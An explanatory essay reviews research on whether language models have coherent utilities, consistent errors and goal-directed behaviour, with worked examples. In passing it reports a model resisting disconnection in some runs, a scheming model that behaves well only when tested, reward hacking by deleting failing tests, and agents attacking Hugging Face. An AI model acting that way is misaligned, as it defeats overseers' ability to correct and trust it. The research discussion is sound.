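Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 chat models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The outcomes came from a set of 500, and the only answers allowed were A and B. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, swapped the two options and asked again, then recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

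They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a standard statistical model of noisy choices. It gives each outcome a utility that varies around a mean μ with variance σ², and predicts that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should pick x about 84% of the time.

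This fit could have failed, because the statistical model has only 1,000 adjustable parameters for the 124,750 pairs that the 500 outcomes form, and the researchers tested it on choices they had not used for fitting. They also fixed the list of outcomes before seeing the choices, so Shah's objection that some utility function fits any behaviour does not apply to this result.

More capable models were more decisive, and a single utility function predicted their choices better. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. This is roughly what one would expect from Yudkowsky's coherence argument, although in his argument agents lose money through cyclic preferences, and these models faced no such loss.

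It is harder to tell which limit produced the change, because the researchers compared models mainly by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which reflect data and training methods as well as size. Every model had also been trained further as a chat assistant, so the study can't show whether next-token prediction alone would have removed the cycles.

Thornley pointed out that avoiding cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility, so two further tests by Mazeika and colleagues are more informative.

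One test measured how models value lotteries. If a model's utility is 1 for $100 and 0 for nothing, its utility for a 50% chance of $100 should be 0.5. More capable models came closer to this standard, both when the prompt gave the probabilities and when the model had to estimate them, as with the winner of a future election.

The other test used 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. Suppose one starting state leads to the good final state 70% of the time and the other does so 20% of the time. If the good final state is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a model that values the starting states only for where they lead should value them at 0.7 and 0.2. More capable models fitted this pattern better. The fit became much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. This is the study's best evidence that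 the models' choices depend on consequences, but the models only answered questions about consequences and did not have to bring any about.

### Whether the prompt decides the answer

Language models' answers can depend on details that shouldn't matter. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports large shifts in answers to survey questions when a scale from "Very important" to "Not at all important" was reversed, or when models had to reply with a number instead of the option's text. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), models' moral judgements on a scale from 1 to 7 differed significantly between versions of the prompt. If models' rankings of outcomes change as easily, the utilities fitted to those rankings reflect the prompt as much as the model.

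The order of the options affected some of the choices that Mazeika and colleagues collected. GPT-4o picked option A when A was $3,000 and B was a car, and it picked A again when the researchers swapped them. With $10,000 it always took the money, and with $1,000 it always took the car. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking A indicates indifference when the model has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, which made the utility functions fit better across many models.

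The better fit is only weak evidence for that interpretation, because a utility function cannot represent position, so averaging over position should improve the fit whatever causes the effect. The car example also has another explanation. Suppose GPT-4o values the car more than $3,000 by 0.2 on some scale, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 0.5. It will then pick A in both orders and look indifferent, even though it prefers the car. With $1,000 or $10,000, the difference in value is larger than the bonus, so position no longer changes the choice. Both explanations fit the data, but under the second, a user who asks only once may get an answer determined by the order instead of the model's preference.

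Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities changed across seven languages, or with typing errors, different phrasing, different option labels, and long stretches of unrelated software logs. The utilities correlated strongly across all these changes, which is a good answer to the objection about wording. But the checks covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so they don't establish that the weaker models were equally stable or that stability improves with size.

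Changing the question format can still give a very different impression of a model's preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly. A forecaster would need to know which answer predicts what the model does.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome: religions, animals, countries and policies. For each of the 28 combinations of model and outcome type, a single ranking predicted at least 88.9% of the held-out choices, with an average of 94.4%. The choices also passed checks for cycles. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, averaged 93.6%, slightly above the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2, so further increases in model size may now make little difference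 on this measure.

A high score of this kind doesn't rule out a mixture of rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) had models compare jokes and other things while varying the order, the labels and the wording of the prompt. It concludes that several rankings predict the models' choices better than one does.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose a model answers like one kind of writer 80% of the time and like another kind, with the opposite ranking, the other 20%. It then picks the first writer's choice in every pair 80% of the time, however far apart the two outcomes are in the ranking. By contrast, if a model with a single noisy ranking and equal variances picks first place over second 80% of the time, and second over third 80% of the time, it picks first over third 95% of the time. But a single ranking still predicts the mixed model's choice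 in every pair if researchers count only which outcome the model picks more often, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they calculated accuracy. An ideal text predictor might well behave like this mixture, since it has to predict writers who disagree.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies a stricter test, though to the preferences a model attributes to a person. If the model judges that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also judge that the person needs $10 to accept the second in place of the first. The models' numbers did not fit one stable utility function. A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another.

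The largest gap is between choosing an outcome and acting on the choice. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The share of answers that named the painting with the highest utility rose with capability, to just over 60% in the largest models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and called the result a "utility-behavior gap" in its subtitle. A model might rank one country's welfare above another's but work no harder on a task that would benefit the preferred country. Preference coherence is therefore some evidence that a model has a stable way of evaluating outcomes, but much weaker evidence that it will pursue the outcomes it ranks highest.

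### The make-up of errors

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked small groups of people to rank 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. The ones that some people ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by others. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, 2026) replaced these opinions with a measurement of AI models' mistakes.

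They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts. The squared bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and the variance measures how much the individual answers scatter around that average. Then

error incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance)

Error incoherence is 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time and 1 for a model whose answers vary but are right on average.

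A rise in error incoherence doesn't mean that a model has become less reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.04, so its error incoherence is 0.50. In a larger model, the squared bias falls to 0.005 and the variance to 0.01. Total error falls from 0.08 to 0.015, but error incoherence rises to 0.67 because squared bias falls by a larger factor than variance.

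Error incoherence, the ratio of variance to error, is easier to interpret in Hägele and colleagues' experiments on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. A model's code either passes or fails each of several automatic tests. If it passes one test in a fraction p of runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error incoherence for that test is therefore p, the pass rate. With several tests, it depends on how the failures are spread.

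| Pass rates on two tests | Average score | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% and 90% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

Two models can both score 50% on a pair of tests even if one always fails the same test and the other could fail either. The incoherence measure captures this difference well. However, a model that improves from 10% to 90% on both tests also becomes far more incoherent by this measure, just because its remaining failures are occasional.

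### Longer reasoning and larger models

The team did the research in summer 2025, mainly on the then-current models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Besides SWE-bench, the tasks included MMLU, the harder science questions of GPQA, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question. In one example, which they chose for its high variance, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between accepting and resisting disconnection in almost every run.

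Their most consistent result came from grouping questions by how long a model reasoned or how many actions it took. The groups with more reasoning or more actions had higher error incoherence, across all the main models and kinds of task.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning goes with higher error incoherence. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer half had clearly higher error incoherence than the shorter half but similar accuracy. On SWE-bench, the same was true of runs with more actions.

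Giving the models larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, raised accuracy and slightly lowered error incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This comparison matters more for the forecast because it changes the resource limit itself, whereas sorting runs by length only shows what kind of run tends to be long. For example, a confused model may both write more and reach an unusual answer. Longer reasoning lowers accuracy on some tasks, but larger budgets mostly helped here.

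Averaging several answers also lowered error incoherence, as the mathematics implies. If the squared bias is 0.02 and the variance is 0.06, averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 0.015 and leaves the bias unchanged, so error incoherence falls from 0.75 to 0.43. Averaging is hard to apply to an agent whose actions can't be undone, because the agent can't take several actions and then average them.

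Model size had no consistent effect on error incoherence. On easy MMLU questions, it was lower for larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors on these questions, but their variance fell more slowly than their bias. Results on GPQA were similar. Error incoherence also tended to rise with size among Gemma 3 models on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 was an exception. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence much better than size did.

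Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a long task unless something corrects it. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a random slip at each of 100 steps. If it never corrects a slip, about 63% of its runs will go wrong, and in different places. If it corrects nine slips out of ten, only about 10% of runs will go wrong. So whether longer tasks bring more erratic failures depends on whether models get better at correcting slips as fast as the tasks get longer.

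### Networks that imitate an optimiser

In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimisation algorithm moving step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. The transformers, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, received positions and steps as strings of digits and learned to predict the next step. They then took 2,048 steps on their own from each of 4,096 starting points.

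Larger networks predicted the steps better and finished closer to the lowest point. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so error incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long sequence. If large models behave the same way, their failures should look more like accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

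But the variance in this experiment comes, unusually, from different starting points. The networks always chose the most probable digit, so repeated runs from one starting point would be identical. Suppose a network always stops one unit short of the lowest point, whichever side it starts from. Its final positions average to the right place, so its squared bias is 0 and its error incoherence is 1. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish this regular shortfall from erratic movement. The networks were also learning to copy an optimiser from examples rather than learning a goal from reward.

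### Objections to the measure

The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error incoherence is not incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a squared bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 has an error incoherence of 99.9%, but it almost never makes a mistake and could competently pursue a goal its developers would dislike. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error incoherence of 0.

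In the comments below the essay, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein wrote that the team had also revised its blog post to make clear that the measure covers only the share of error that comes from variance. It doesn't cover the total error or how consistent a model's successful runs are.

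He argued that the measure is still interesting, because developers work hard to reduce the total error but put no meaningful pressure on how much of it is variance. If the remaining failures are mostly variance, a model that does something its developers didn't train it to do is less likely to do the same thing in every run. That is an advantage, since many copies of a model can't easily work towards an unintended goal if each copy fails differently.

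The reply is persuasive for errors that show up in tests. Sohl-Dickstein says a model that schemes against its developers would count as a bias-dominated failure, because it consistently achieves an outcome they don't want. This is true once the model acts on its scheme. But if it behaves well whenever someone is testing it, the test records no such error to split into bias and variance.

The essay also accuses the paper of selective emphasis on size, because error incoherence fell or stayed the same in most of the experiments as models grew. For Gemma 3, it fell on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein answers that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that incoherence clearly rises in two of the three settings, the 2023 survey of opinions and the networks that imitate an optimiser. In the third, the only one with real language models, the result depends on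 difficulty. The evidence therefore supports the claim that larger models don't reliably make more consistent mistakes, but not the stronger claim that their mistakes generally become less consistent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that longer reasoning is correlated with more varied answers and acknowledges the control for difficulty, but questions whether that control reveals anything about the models. For many questions, a short plausible argument might support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could support any of them. Longer runs would then produce more varied answers because of how the question is built, regardless of the model. The control can't exclude this, because it compares runs that differ in length by chance. The results with larger reasoning budgets do count against a simple version in which length alone makes answers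 vary, but a larger budget may also let a model check its work, so the two effects could be masking each other.

Hägele and colleagues make an exception for badly chosen objectives. They divide bias into a part that comes from missing the training objective and a part that comes from training on the wrong objective. As models improve, the variance and the first part should shrink, but the second should not. Suppose a developer rewards a model for passing software tests, and the best way to get the reward is to delete any test that fails. A better-trained model will delete failing tests more consistently, so its error incoherence, measured against what the developer wanted, should fall.

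### How fully models use their abilities

A model can fail at a goal because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

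GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

A value of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, whose heights range from 5 to 10 centimetres. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. For an 8-centimetre block, the typical error is 0.8 centimetres after one measurement and 0.2 after averaging 16. Everitt and colleagues separately asked the model to estimate one block's height, to find out how well it can measure. They then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well.

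With four blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the best two make one of 17. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 16.8 but reaches only 16.2. It scores 0.67, because it gains 1.2 centimetres over random choice out of the 1.8 its measuring ability allows. A model that measures badly and could reach only 16.4 scores 1 if it reaches that height, even though its towers are not the tallest possible. The measure compares a model with its constrained optimum instead of the unconstrained ideal. It is one of the few direct tests of the forecast's premise that today's models are near that optimum.

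In other tasks, models divided blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or built the towers while the environment sometimes replaced an action with a random one or inserted a distracting passage from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. They could estimate a height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but often took too few measurements when estimating was the first step of a larger task. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat.

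Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to making full use of their abilities. Gemini 2.0 Flash was from Google's lighter, cheaper line, yet it ranked above Gemini 1.5 Pro, so newer training may have mattered more than size. These models are now well out of date, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those often invented the environment's responses. The results are therefore better evidence that models can fail to make full use of their abilities than of how large that gap is today.

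The measure also infers a model's ability, its denominator, from performance on the separate tasks, so a model that used little of its ability there would appear less able than it is and score too high. Combining several steps may be a separate ability, in which case a model that measures well but loses track of its results halfway through a larger task could score low even while using its full ability. Everitt and colleagues report that longer prompts alone don't account for the shortfall, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

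*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies an agent that moves across a grid towards a goal. The researchers compared its moves with those of optimal policies and used probes to recover information from its internal activity. The agent's performance varied with the difficulty of the task, but changes that left the difficulty the same had little effect. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several steps long. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this information. A network that only followed habits would have less need for such a map. But because the researchers chose the goal and put the agent in a small world, the study can show how a model may pursue a goal it is given but can't establish whether it has goals of its own.

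Longer tasks outside such small worlds are harder to score because nobody can calculate the best possible behaviour. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described how a large group of OpenAI agents kept up a coordinated attack on the company Hugging Face. This account records sustained goal pursuit but doesn't measure coherence.

### How preference coherence and error incoherence can rise together

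Larger models' preferences fit one utility function better, while their mistakes on hard tasks become less consistent. Both findings can be true because the two measurements treat variation between runs differently. Mazeika and colleagues average repeated answers before they fit a ranking, so a model that keeps changing its answer looks close to indifferent. Hägele and colleagues count the same changes as variance. Claude Sonnet 4's answers about disconnection could therefore fit a utility function well, as a near tie, and also have high error incoherence.

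The tasks also differ, since choosing A or B takes a single token, while repairing software can take dozens of actions, each of which can go wrong. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, where little can go wrong along the way.

Suppose a small model's preferences form cycles in 10% of triples, and it fails a difficult programming test every time, so its error incoherence on that test is 0. A larger model's preferences form cycles in only 1% of triples, and it passes the test in 70% of runs. Its squared bias is 0.09 and its variance is 0.21, so its error incoherence is 0.7. The larger model has more coherent preferences and is better at the task, but it is harder to predict which of its attempts will fail.
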